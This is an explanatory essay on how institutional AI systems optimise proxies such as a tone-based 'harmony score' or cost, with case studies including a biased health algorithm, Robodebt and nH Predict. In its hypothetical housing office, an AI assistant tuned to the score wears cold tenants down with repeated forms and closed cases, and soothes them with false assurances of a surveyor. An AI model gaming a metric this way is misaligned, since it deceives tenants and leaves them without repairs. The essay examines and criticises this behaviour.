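# When institutional AI optimises harmony or efficiency instead of what people value

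## What it means for a measure to replace the goal

Institutional AI is the general name for AI systems that public bodies, companies and platforms use to make decisions about people, rank them and shape how staff treat them. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) and a companion paper from the same year instead use the phrase for a governance framework that holds groups of AI agents to rules through monitoring, rewards and sanctions.

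An institution that brings in such a system has a goal for the people it affects, such as warm homes or children who can read. That remains the goal whether or not anyone can measure it. Often nobody can measure it cheaply or in time, so the institution uses a quantity it can measure instead, called a proxy. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, lists familiar examples: clicks as a proxy for what readers like, pupils' test scores for good teaching, and arrests for crime.

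A proxy that is only reported each quarter may do little harm. It becomes a proxy objective when someone trains, tunes or manages a system to increase it. Google, for example, took longer viewing on YouTube as a sign that people were happier with the videos they found. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, told Thomas's readers that conspiracy videos did well as a result, because viewers who come to believe that all other media lie to them keep watching.

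Optimisation pressure is how strongly a system searches for, or selects, whatever scores highest on the proxy. An assistant that drafts five hundred replies, scores them all and sends the highest-scoring one is under far more pressure than an assistant that drafts one reply and sends it, even if the scoring rule is the same. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI systems that do research, since two of them can share an evaluator and still differ in how aggressively they search against it. Overoptimisation occurs when the search goes so far that further gains on the proxy make results worse on the actual goal.

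### The housing office

A hypothetical housing office has 1,000 tenants. When something breaks, an AI assistant answers the tenants' messages, books repair visits and closes the cases. The office wants its tenants to live in homes in good repair, but it can't inspect 1,000 flats every month, so it tracks the tone of the messages instead. Software rates each message from 0 (furious) to 100 (content). The monthly average is the harmony score, which is meant to show how calm or content the tenants are. The office tunes the assistant to raise this score.

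Suppose 100 tenants write in January. Ninety have small requests and write pleasant messages that score 80 each. The other ten have no heating, and their messages score 20 each. The harmony score is the average, 74.

The assistant can raise the overall score by getting the boilers mended. The ten tenants' replies then score 80, like everyone else's, and the overall score rises to 80.

The AI can also soothe the ten by apologising, using their first names and promising that somebody is looking into it. They are still cold, but their messages now score 60, and the overall score is 78.

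Or it can discourage them from writing at all, by giving them a longer form, requesting photographs a third time, or closing the case and asking them to start again. Once the ten give up, the average covers only the ninety who were pleasant all along, and the score is 80.

So mending the boiler and wearing the tenant down produce the same score, and wearing the tenant down is cheaper. Nobody at the office has to intend this. If the tuning process tries different replies and keeps the ones that go with a higher score, it will keep obstructive replies along with helpful ones, because the score doesn't measure whether the flat is warm.

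Inside the system, the measure replaces the goal on the day the tuning starts, but the same replacement can happen more slowly among the staff. A manager who sees 80 on the dashboard every month may come to believe that the homes are in good order. Researchers call this surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the thing it measures. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, thinks it is especially common where the goal was vague to begin with, because people then have little to compare the number with.

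### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The idea that a measure becomes less reliable once it is made a target is about fifty years old, and its best-known version comes from banking. In the early 1970s, central banks could not control inflation directly, so many began to target the quantity of money. Money can be counted in several ways, and each country tended to choose the count that had until then kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975, many of those relationships had broken down.

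The British economist Charles Goodhart tells the story himself in *Goodhart's law* (2018). He grants that the oil shock and a property boom and bust would have explained some of the decline, but says the breakdowns seemed worst in the counts that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He certainly had in mind Britain's own experience after it changed its approach to monetary management in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of the 1975 paper, called the results "troublesome and at times unhappy".

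People who face a target change their behaviour to meet it, which is also the core of what economists call the Lucas critique. In his later account, Goodhart adds that the authorities change their behaviour too. Once they have announced a target, they want to show that they have met it, and they may ignore manipulation they notice in order to claim success. The housing office would have the same reason not to ask why ten tenants stopped writing.

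Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion independently and probably earlier. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. His claim, now called Campbell's law, is that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number and the more the number distorts the process it was supposed to monitor.

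His clearest example is a school experiment in Texarkana. Private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on how far each pupil's test score rose. The contractors were found to be teaching the answers to particular questions on the final test. They argued in their defence that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test. Most people found this scandalous, although the contractors' reading of the agreement is hard to fault.

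Campbell thought tests could be good indicators of achievement as long as teachers were teaching for general competence. Once the score became the purpose, he thought, tests lost this value and distorted the teaching. He acknowledged that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence that people usually quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on audit in British universities that she adapted from a lecture she had given at Girton College, Cambridge. She owed the idea to Hoskin, who had written in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996) that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In her next sentence, which is less famous but more exact and is also quoted in *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*,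 Strathern wrote that the more people come to expect a certain exam performance, the worse the exam becomes at telling candidates apart.

The three writers disagree about what goes wrong, though people often treat their ideas as one law, and for most purposes that does no harm. The housing office example shows how their views differ.

Goodhart's remark is about a statistical regularity. Before the office tuned its assistant, angry messages correlated with broken boilers, so a manager could infer one from the other. After the tuning, the manager could no longer do this.

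Campbell's law is about a social process, such as the repair service gradually becoming a service for calming people down. Deleting the score would not by itself reverse that change. In Campbell's police example, departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve, rewarded burglars for confessing to other unsolved burglaries. This led to unjust sentences and an inaccurate clearance rate, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more burglaries, and some of the confessions were probably false.

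Strathern's point is that a score can stop being informative even when nobody cheats. If every block of flats scores 95 every month, the score no longer distinguishes well-run blocks from neglected ones.

Manheim similarly distinguishes the two older claims. Campbell was looking at how people exploit a metric, and Goodhart at how an inference about a system breaks down when the rules change.

Goodhart has since applied his law to machine learning. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) imagine a statistician who fits a prediction model to unmanipulated historical data and then publishes it. The next group of people know the formula and alter their own figures, at some sacrifice, to get a better prediction. Other things equal, they make the largest changes to the figures with the most weight. If the statistician keeps using the old formula, the predictions will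 therefore be too high for everybody. The housing office differs in that the tenants have no particular wish to raise the harmony score, and the assistant alters the figures through its effect on what they write.

### Three faults that people run together

When somebody complains that a score "doesn't work", they may mean quite different things, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

**The proxy is a poor measure from the start.** Thomas recounts a study in which researchers searched medical records for the factors that best predict a stroke. Several of the strongest predictors, including accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, made no medical sense. The records identified stroke patients by whether they had gone to a doctor, had the right tests and received a billing code for stroke. So, without anyone gaming the measure, the model had largely learned to pick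 out people who use a lot of health care.

*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives a general reason to expect a measure to replace the goal. Whoever builds a proxy has limited time and money, and the long-term outcomes that matter are often still unknown when a decision is due. For example, before accepting a study, journal editors would like to know whether other researchers can repeat it, but they can't know that yet.

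In the housing office, tone would be a poor measure from the start if some tenants wrote meekly about a gas leak while others wrote furiously about a squeaking door. Optimising less aggressively for tone would not help, and the office would need a different measure. It could check for this problem before switching the system on by inspecting a sample of flats and comparing their condition with the tenants' messages.

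A good measure of a goal can fail once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Manheim gives the example of a teacher who correctly notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. Students then ask questions for the marks, and those questions are likely to get in the way of learning.

A check against old data cannot catch this fault, because the data were collected before the proxy was being optimised. The housing office could find in its sample of flats that tone had tracked repairs closely for years, and still end up with the assistant that wears tenants down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. Designers have to test the proxy under the kind of optimisation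 pressure it will face in use.

How much damage to expect is not fully settled. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* reads earlier work as agreeing that the gap between proxy and true quality widens as optimisation pressure grows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that not every proxy becomes harmful, and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance on the target. Both can be true, because performance on the goal can keep improving while the score rises faster. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes worse cases, in which extra optimisation stops helping the goal or damages it, depending on how large the proxy's rare errors can get. An office can't tell from a rising score which of these cases it is in.

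**Even when a proxy is accurate, its total can hide harm to individuals.** In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell describes an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. The total could have been correct, and rising, while the hardest cases got no help.

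Suppose the housing office stopped measuring tone and could instead measure exactly how well each of its 1,000 tenants lived. If it tuned the assistant to raise the average, a small improvement for 990 tenants could still outweigh the harm to ten who spend the winter without heat. A more accurate measure would not help those ten, so somebody has to look at their situation separately.

The faults can occur together. The employment office had both pressure and a total that hid people, and a tone score could easily start out weak and then get worse. It is still useful to ask about each fault separately, because an office that has just bought better tone-reading software may believe it has fixed them all.

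Manheim adds that, before anyone measures anything, the institution may not have a single goal. If the members of a committee want incompatible things, there may be no metric that matches what all of them want. The housing office could well be in that position, with a director who mainly wants fewer complaints and tenants who want hot water. Manheim advises having the argument before choosing a metric and settling for a compromise everyone can live with, because he thinks a metric built on incompatible goals is often worse than doing nothing.

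## Deciding what the system is for

Arguing about the system's purpose first, as Manheim advises, only helps if somebody writes down the conclusion. If the Texarkana agreement had said that the children should be able to read a page they had never seen before, the contractors who taught the test answers would have had no defence. The housing office needs a sentence like that before it looks at any software. It already has thousands of messages whose tone a program can rate, and if it starts from that data, it will find it easy to believe that tone was what it cared about all along.

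Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, split giving an AI system a goal into three steps. The principal, whoever delegates the task, works out what they want, then conveys it to the system, and the system turns it into actions. Things can go wrong at each step, and the first is harder than it looks, because people weigh many aims against one another without noticing. Korinek and Balwit imagine somebody telling a system to "make us happy". That could mean pleasant feelings from moment to moment or satisfaction with life as a whole, and the two call for different actions.

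### Whose goal it is

The three steps leave open who the principal is. Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. A socially aligned system pursues goals consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The gap between the two comes from externalities, the economic term for effects on people who did not agree to them and receive no compensation.

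The paper uses two versions of one story to show the difference between direct and social alignment failures. In both, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. In the first version, Mark is dismayed. He gave the system too narrow a goal, so direct alignment has failed. In the second, he finds out about the polarisation and carries on. The system is doing what he wants, so the failure is social, even though the software could be identical in both versions.

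The same goes for the assistant that wears tenants down. If the director of the housing office wants warm homes, the director has chosen the wrong measure and will welcome a better one. If the director wants fewer complaints before a budget review, the assistant is working as intended, and better engineering will not make the flats warmer. In that case somebody other than the director, such as a tenants' panel or a regulator, needs a say in the goal.

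More than two parties may also be involved. Korinek and Balwit note that different organisations can create, run and control the same system. The company that sells the assistant wants the office to renew its contract. The repairs coordinator, who uses it every day, wants full routes and few return trips, while tenants want hot water. A man whose ceiling is dripping because of a burst pipe upstairs is also affected, though he may never have sent the assistant a message.

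Asking everybody won't always produce a complete ranking of what matters. Suppose three tenants compare faster repairs, lower rent and quieter building works. One ranks them in that order. Another puts lower rent first, then quieter works, then faster repairs. The third puts quieter works first, then faster repairs, then lower rent. By two votes to one, they prefer faster repairs to lower rent, lower rent to quieter works, and quieter works to faster repairs, so each option loses to another. Condorcet noticed this in 1785. Kenneth Arrow later proved that, under conditions most people find reasonable, no rule for combining rankings reliably avoids such problems unless one person decides everything.

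Korinek and Balwit propose holding a system to the choices on which nearly everyone agrees and admitting that the rest are unsettled. The three tenants will probably agree that repairing a flat's heating should come before fixing a squeaking door. Rights are a common way to record such agreements because they settle a few things and leave people free to argue about everything else.

Trusting a kind director instead of doing this work is risky. Korinek and Balwit grant that a perfectly altruistic operator would solve the problem in theory, but they write that the altruist becomes a dictator once their picture of what people want differs from what people do want. The risk is greatest where no democratic process can correct that picture.

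### The case for harmony and efficiency

A well-meaning landlord may want calm and speed too. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, held that pleasure is "the only good", in the words of the University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine*. The economist Richard Layard wrote in 2005 that "happiness should become the goal of policy" (quoted in *Political economy of happiness*, 2013). If they are right, a service succeeds when it leaves people more content.

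Frey and Stutzer (2008) give the best short statement of this case in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, though they reject its conclusion. They accept that surveys can measure happiness usefully. People who report being happy smile more in company, sleep better and are less likely to kill themselves, and their friends and spouses also rate them as happy. A happiness figure also covers things that national income mostly leaves out, such as friendship and control over one's own life. It measures results, whereas national accounts value public services by what they cost to provide. It also gives everyone equal weight, unlike prices, which mostly reflect the wishes of people with money to spend. In a survey of the housing office's tenants, a tenant in arrears would count for as much as anyone else.

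Conflict also does harm. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) write in *Full-Stack Alignment* that when AI agents negotiate and fail to cooperate, the result can be anything from a missed bargain to war. In a block of flats, the result of failed cooperation is more likely to be that a tenant stops letting the plumber in and a leak goes on for another month.

Efficiency has a similar defence in welfare economics. A social welfare function gives each available choice a score for how good it is for society. The utilitarian version adds up everyone's utility, or well-being, with equal weight:

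W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

If an extra pound of consumption adds the same utility whoever gets it, maximising W, the sum of individual utilities, amounts to maximising total consumption. Korinek and Balwit point out that economists call this maximising efficiency, and that it doesn't account for who gets what. Under a function based on the philosopher John Rawls's ideas, the aim would instead be to raise the utility of the person who has the least of it.

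Efficiency at the housing office partly determines how long tenants go without heating. If ten flats each wait fourteen days for a boiler repair, that adds up to 140 days without heating. If the wait falls to three days, the total is 30. Lower costs also let the office help more tenants. With £40,000 a month, it can make 200 visits at £200 each, or 250 at £160. Efficiency therefore matters to tenants as well as managers.

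So both goals deserve a place, with conditions. The sum of consumption counts £100 the same for a tenant who can't afford to heat her flat as for one who can, so others' gains can offset one person's loss. The £40 saved on each visit helps tenants only if the office spends it on them. The argument from happiness supports calm only where calm is a sign of happiness, so Bentham would reject an assistant that quiets ten people who are still cold.

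### What a contented person may still lack

Suppose the office could do better than silence and make every tenant feel content. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asked whether feeling content is all there is to a good life. He imagined a machine that stimulates the brain to give a person any experience they choose, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while their body floats in a tank. While plugged in, they believe it is all happening. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, for three reasons. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone in a tank is neither brave nor kind. We also want contact with a reality that people did not build.

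In a later version, from 1989, Nozick described a more ordinary case, a person who is happy because they believe they have a faithful partner, loving children and admired artistic work. In fact, the partner is having affairs, the children detest their parent and the admirers are pretending. Few of us would want that life for our children, however good it felt. The housing assistant can do something similar on a smaller scale if it stops a tenant worrying about damp by telling her that a surveyor is looking into it when there is no surveyor.

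The evidence on what people would choose is more mixed than Nozick expected. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants in a 2014 study by Dan Weijers refused to plug into the machine. But about a third of the refusals seemed to ignore the thought experiment's rules, for instance because participants worried that the machine might break. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in the machine, and only 13% chose to leave for reality. When Weijers asked about a stranger who had already spent half her life connected, 55% chose the machine for her. Many philosophers now attribute much of the original result to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has.

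Defenders of Nozick have since compared two lives that feel exactly the same, only one of which is real. In one such study, by Richard Rowland in 2017, more than 90% of participants chose the real life. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rowland did not let participants answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the answer that anyone who thinks only feelings matter would give.

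The housing office does not need to settle the theory before listing honesty as a goal separate from contentment. If its tenants mostly want the truth about the flats they live in, a public body that acts for them has good reason to respect that wish, even if it comes from habit.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different problem, which can arise without AI. People who have gone without for a long time may lower their hopes to match what seems possible. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* quotes his remark that feasibility affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". Philosophers call such wishes adaptive preferences. Sen refuses to measure well-being by happiness partly because people in dire circumstances may have learned to be pleased with little. For example, a tenant who has had a faulty boiler for eleven winters may write a friendly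 note about it, while a new tenant is furious after two days. An office that prioritises repairs by how content tenants are will send the plumber to the new tenant first.

Frey and Stutzer report evidence that people adapt. In one study that followed people over time, life satisfaction fell after a moderate disability and had almost fully recovered two years later, while recovery from a severe disability was incomplete. After a rise in income, two-thirds or more of the gain in satisfaction wears off within about a year. They then ask whether, if two people suffer the same injury in a car crash, a court should award less money to the one who copes better. Measuring happiness can't settle that, because someone has to decide beforehand whether adaptation should count.

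Sen's idea also has a drawback, because an office that may discount what tenants say they want can discount anything. *Amartya Sen as paternalist*, published by the IEA, a British free-market think tank, makes this complaint about Sen's refusal to treat people's choices as a reliable guide to their interests. The complaint has force against an official who tells a satisfied tenant that she is really unhappy, but much less against a goal about the condition of the flat. For example, the office can be obliged to provide every tenant with a working boiler and still let tenants decide whether to use it.

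### Why Frey and Stutzer would not maximise happiness

Frey and Stutzer's main objection is political. They think that a plan to maximise national happiness assumes a "benevolent dictator", a government with no aim except to make people happy, and they set out a small model to show what is wrong with the assumption. Happiness H depends on things the government can influence, X, and on things it can't, Z, such as age and genes:

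H = H(X, Z)

Votes V depend on happiness, but also directly on X and on outside events Y:

V = V(H, X, Y)

Politicians want some mixture, G, of the population's happiness, private benefits from holding office, P, and their party's ideological aims, I:

G = G(H, P, I)

They choose X to maximise G, provided that they win enough votes to stay in power. They pursue G, including P and I, when re-election looks safe, and votes when it looks doubtful. They don't maximise H in either case, except under very restrictive conditions. The model also applies to a housing office if "contract renewal" replaces "re-election", with little other change.

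The plan also reduces citizens to "metric stations" that send in readings and leaves out the arguing, organising and voting through which people work out what they want. Some citizens may put loyalty, responsibility or freedom ahead of happiness.

Governments could also manipulate a happiness index, as they already do with other numbers that voters judge them by. Frey and Stutzer mention governments that stop counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce, and the accounting tricks that several European countries used to meet the deficit limit for joining the single currency. A happiness index would be easier to manipulate, because it can be defined in many ways and nobody can check an answer against the feeling behind it. *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) lists some methods. A government could leave prisoners out of the survey and include tourists, or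 follow up with people who did not reply in prosperous areas but not in areas of high unemployment. It could also discard very unhappy answers as insincere, or switch to another index when the current one falls.

Respondents can distort the index as well. Frey and Gallus expect left-wing voters under a right-wing government to report being less happy than they are, and right-wing voters to report being happier than they are, since they lose nothing by answering falsely.

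Frey and Gallus call their conclusion unambiguous, which overstates their evidence. They show that governments would have the motive and the means to distort a happiness index, and have manipulated other statistics, but they describe no case of a government caught distorting such an index. The point about respondents also looks weak at national scale, where one answer among thousands changes almost nothing. It is stronger in a housing office, where tenants will soon learn to write angrily if the assistant sends plumbers to the angriest tenants first.

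Frey and Stutzer still support measuring happiness, and they signed a public call for national indicators of well-being. They want several indicators, broken down by region and locality, for citizens and politicians to use in argument. They also want research on which institutions help people to pursue their own idea of a good life. In *The use of happiness research for public policy*, Frey and Stutzer (2012) repeat that maximising an indicator is not a shortcut to the best policy.

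### Recording why people want things

Edelman and colleagues agree that a single number loses too much, and propose changing what institutions record in the first place. In their main example, someone joins a social network because she wants meaningful connection. The recommendation system records her clicks and viewing time as engagement, the company counts her among its daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Every figure may be correct, but nobody could tell from the revenue whether she made a friend. Edelman and colleagues call their remedy full-stack alignment, which means simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value.

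*Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's announcement of the research programme, describes the same loss in medicine, where a patient's wish to be well turns into billable procedures. The people involved may eventually forget they wanted anything else, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture.

Edelman and colleagues argue that choices mix a person's values with impulse, social pressure, addiction and passing fads, so a platform can't conclude that users want to scroll just because they keep scrolling. Someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or her family is pushing her. Economists have tried to correct for this by excluding choices that people make while addicted or badly informed, but somebody still has to decide what counts as addiction or good information, which can't be determined from the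 choices alone.

Writing values down in ordinary language is not enough either, in their view. Suppose a developer tells an AI system to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, while refusing would help the student learn, and the instruction doesn't specify which kind of help the developer meant.

They propose "thick models of value", which are structured records of what people care about, why, and how one value relates to another. Their most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord, one of the paper's core contributors, and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some begin with a position, for instance that the Bible forbids it. The model then asks what they would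 pay attention to in choosing a good response, and some of them mention whether the girl can talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one such value to another in that situation. The researchers combine these judgements into a graph and use it to identify the values that participants collectively rate as wisest.

A tenant might write to the housing office, "Stop sending me messages." A record of her preferences would show that she wants fewer messages. Someone who asked her why might learn that she takes unpaid leave whenever she gets a message that a plumber may come, and that she would be happy with one message giving the right date.

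The paper's own table of the approach's problems lists it as "Still mostly theoretical" and adds that few implementations exist. In the best figure the paper offers, 89% of a representative sample of Americans thought the process and result of Moral Graph Elicitation were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is encouraging about the interviews, but it doesn't show whether a system built on them would treat anyone better.

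Someone also has to decide what counts as a genuine value. Edelman and colleagues compare their models to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence but leaves the speaker free to choose its content, yet a filter on form can also remove content. One approach they describe leaves out anything a person wants only as a means to something else, and their example is "acquiring wealth". A tenant who says she most wants a lower heating bill could find her answer excluded. Whoever designs that filter is in much the same position as Korinek and Balwit's altruist. Moral Graph Elicitation helps by letting participants judge one another's values, but the researchers still choose the definition of a value. Until there is more evidence, the sensible part to borrow is asking people why they want something and keeping their reasons in their own words.

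### A goal statement for the housing office

Suppose the office interviews thirty tenants, including the ten without heating and several who have stopped writing to it. Staff, tenants and a tenants' panel then agree on a one-page list of aims. The aims here are invented, and a real office would have to get its own from its tenants. Each aim includes its reason, so that whoever later chooses a measure or instructs the assistant has more guidance than "be helpful".

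> The repair service exists so that every tenant has a warm, dry and safe home, however they write to us and whether or not they complain. Tenants want the truth about their repairs because they arrange work and childcare around them, so we give a date when we have one and say so when we don't. They want to be able to chase us, and to be angry with us, without losing their place in the queue, and a furious message about a cold flat contains information we need. They also want us to respect their time and privacy, because these are their homes, so we ask for a photograph once and agree a time before we come in. Tenants and staff both want calm, civil dealings, and quick, cheap repairs let us mend more homes. We pursue calm and savings by mending things, not by making problems harder to report, promising visits we have not booked, or leaving one home cold because the average looks good. Tenants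 disagree about evening visits and about whether savings should go towards lower rents or new windows, and the tenants' panel, not the assistant, decides these questions every April.

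## Choosing a measure of efficiency: cost, speed and savings

The housing office now has a page of aims, and one of them is that repairs should be quick and cheap. Its database records what each visit cost, how many days each case took to close and how much of the repairs budget is left. Those figures are probably accurate, but they may not measure efficient repair. The office can find out a good deal about whether any of them does before it tunes the assistant to improve one.

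### Testing a measure before anyone optimises it

Social scientists use the term "construct" for a concept that nobody can observe directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) give teacher effectiveness and the risk that someone will reoffend as examples. A computer system has to use a proxy for the construct, and construct validity is the extent to which the proxy captures it. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people describe as unfairness in such systems come directly from a mismatch between the construct and its proxy, and that designers could have foreseen some of these harms.

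Validity comes in degrees, and a measure that works in one setting can fail in another. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, describes several kinds of validity from Jacobs and Wallach's framework. A measure has content validity if it covers every relevant aspect of the concept, and convergent validity if it correlates with other measures of the same concept. It has predictive validity if it predicts what ought to follow. For example, if a quickly closed case means a good repair, tenants whose cases close quickly should seldom write again about the same fault. A measure has hypothesis validity if its results agree with what people already have reason to believe about the concept.

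The paper also distinguishes random from systematic error. If staff sometimes type the wrong date, the mistakes mostly cancel out over a thousand cases. But if contractors always mark a job as finished when they order the part, the average completion time will be too low however many cases the office collects.

To test a candidate measure, the office first writes the goal beside it, which is to make the home warm, dry and safe again with as little delay and expense as possible. It then lists the ways the measure could improve while the home stays cold.

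| Measure | How it could improve without a better repair |
|---|---|
| Average cost per visit | Send someone cheaper who has to come back twice. One £200 visit becomes three £90 visits, so the average falls while the total rises to £270. |
| Average days until a case closes | Close the case on booking a plumber, and open a new one if the tenant writes again. |
| Money saved on repairs | Refuse requests, or make them harder to submit. |

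It also helps to list work that serves the goal without changing the measure. In 2022 the New York Times reported that UnitedHealth Group, an American health insurer, had marked social workers down for idle keyboards while they were speaking with patients. The measure was bad from the start because listening to patients involves no typing, which anyone who listed a social worker's daily tasks would have noticed.

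The last part of the test compares the measure with the goal in different groups of people. Suppose the office inspects 100 flats where it has closed a case. Fifty of the tenants reported the fault through an app and 50 by telephone through an interpreter. Cases took five days on average in both groups, but the repair has worked in 47 of the app users' flats and only 35 of the interpreter users' flats. An office that tracked only speed would conclude that it treats both groups equally well.

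### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

The best-known failure of this kind came from American health care, where health systems used commercial algorithms to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm, which they described as typical of an industry-wide approach that affected millions of patients.

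The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. If the score had measured need equally well in both groups, these patients should have been about equally ill. But the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

The fault lay in the label, the quantity a model learns to predict. The designers had chosen future health care costs, which depend on whether patients can get care as well as on how sick they are. American health care spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Cost looks like a sensible measure of need because sick people tend to cost more, and insurers have plenty of data on it.

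Of two people with equally severe diabetes, one might see a specialist every month and cost $12,000 a year, while the other can't get appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicted both figures to the dollar would rank the first person as needier, so making the model more accurate would not have helped. Cost was a poor label for deciding who needed a call from a nurse, although it was a good one for an insurer forecasting next year's bills.

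Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the bias more than halved the number of Black patients the algorithm identified for extra care. They write in their abstract that removing the disparity would raise "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help" from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Cost was a bad proxy for illness from the start, even without anyone gaming it. Patients had no reason to run up costs in order to look ill. The remedy is to change the label from cost to illness, but illness also has to be measured from records. A diagnosis can have the same fault as cost, as in Thomas's stroke example, because someone who never sees a doctor never receives one. Whoever changes the label therefore has to compare the groups again afterwards.

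### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's Robodebt scheme used division rather than machine learning. The Department of Human Services proposed it to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the financial year 2010–11, and the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015. The goal was reasonable enough, since the state could ask people to repay any benefits they had received beyond what the law allowed.

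To find real overpayments, the department had to know what people had earned while they were claiming. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's annual income evenly across the year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on the method for the later royal commission, explained on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that it assumed people had stable earnings when they often didn't. It worked especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

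A hypothetical student shows how the error arises. Suppose her benefit is paid in full if she earns up to A$300 in a fortnight, and falls by 50 cents for each dollar above that. She studies for 16 fortnights, earns nothing and claims the full benefit. Then she stops claiming and works for the other ten fortnights of the year, earning A$2,080 in each, or A$20,800 in total. She has followed the rules and owes nothing.

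Averaging divides A$20,800 by 26 and concludes that she earned A$800 every fortnight, including the 16 when she was claiming. That is A$500 over the limit, so her benefit should apparently have been A$250 lower each time:

16 × A$250 = A$4,000

The same formula would give the right answer for somebody who had earned A$800 every fortnight. The method therefore creates false debts for people without steady jobs, who are more likely to need benefits.

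The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the department used it, did not produce accurate results. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each.

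This proxy was also bad from the start, and checking a few hundred averages against old payslips would have shown that. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes wrote that she had expected to find out how such a "patently unreliable" method became part of a government scheme. She was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

Pressure to find savings may help to explain why Robodebt lasted. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme was already being heavily criticised in public by the end of 2016. The government kept it until November 2019. When a scheme is judged by its budget savings, a false debt looks the same as a real one until somebody disputes it, so a larger total makes the scheme appear more successful.

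### nH Predict and the length of a stay

UnitedHealth, the company in the keyboard case, also owns naviHealth, whose nH Predict algorithm forecasts how long patients will need care after they leave hospital. It compares each new patient with a database of about six million others to estimate how many days of care they will need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

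Many older Americans belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run the public health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer gains when a member uses less care. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, puts the average cost of a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2022 at about $14,650. Thirty days of nursing visits at home cost about $1,907.

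A forecast of this kind can predict the average stay reasonably well and still be wrong for an individual patient. If half of a group of similar patients need ten days and the other half need 24, the average is 17 days, which none of them needs. In a 2019 case, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, a document appears to project that a patient would need 16.6 days, based on "similar patients". The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day.

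HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. Even as an average over many patients, the target leaves little room for a doctor to disagree with the projection. It also makes the forecast impossible to check, because stays will end close to the projected day whether or not patients are ready to go home.

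According to Senate staff, the denial rate for care after a hospital stay at UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities the rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed those requests. These increases barely showed in UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate, the one the public can see, which went from 7.3% to 7.6%.

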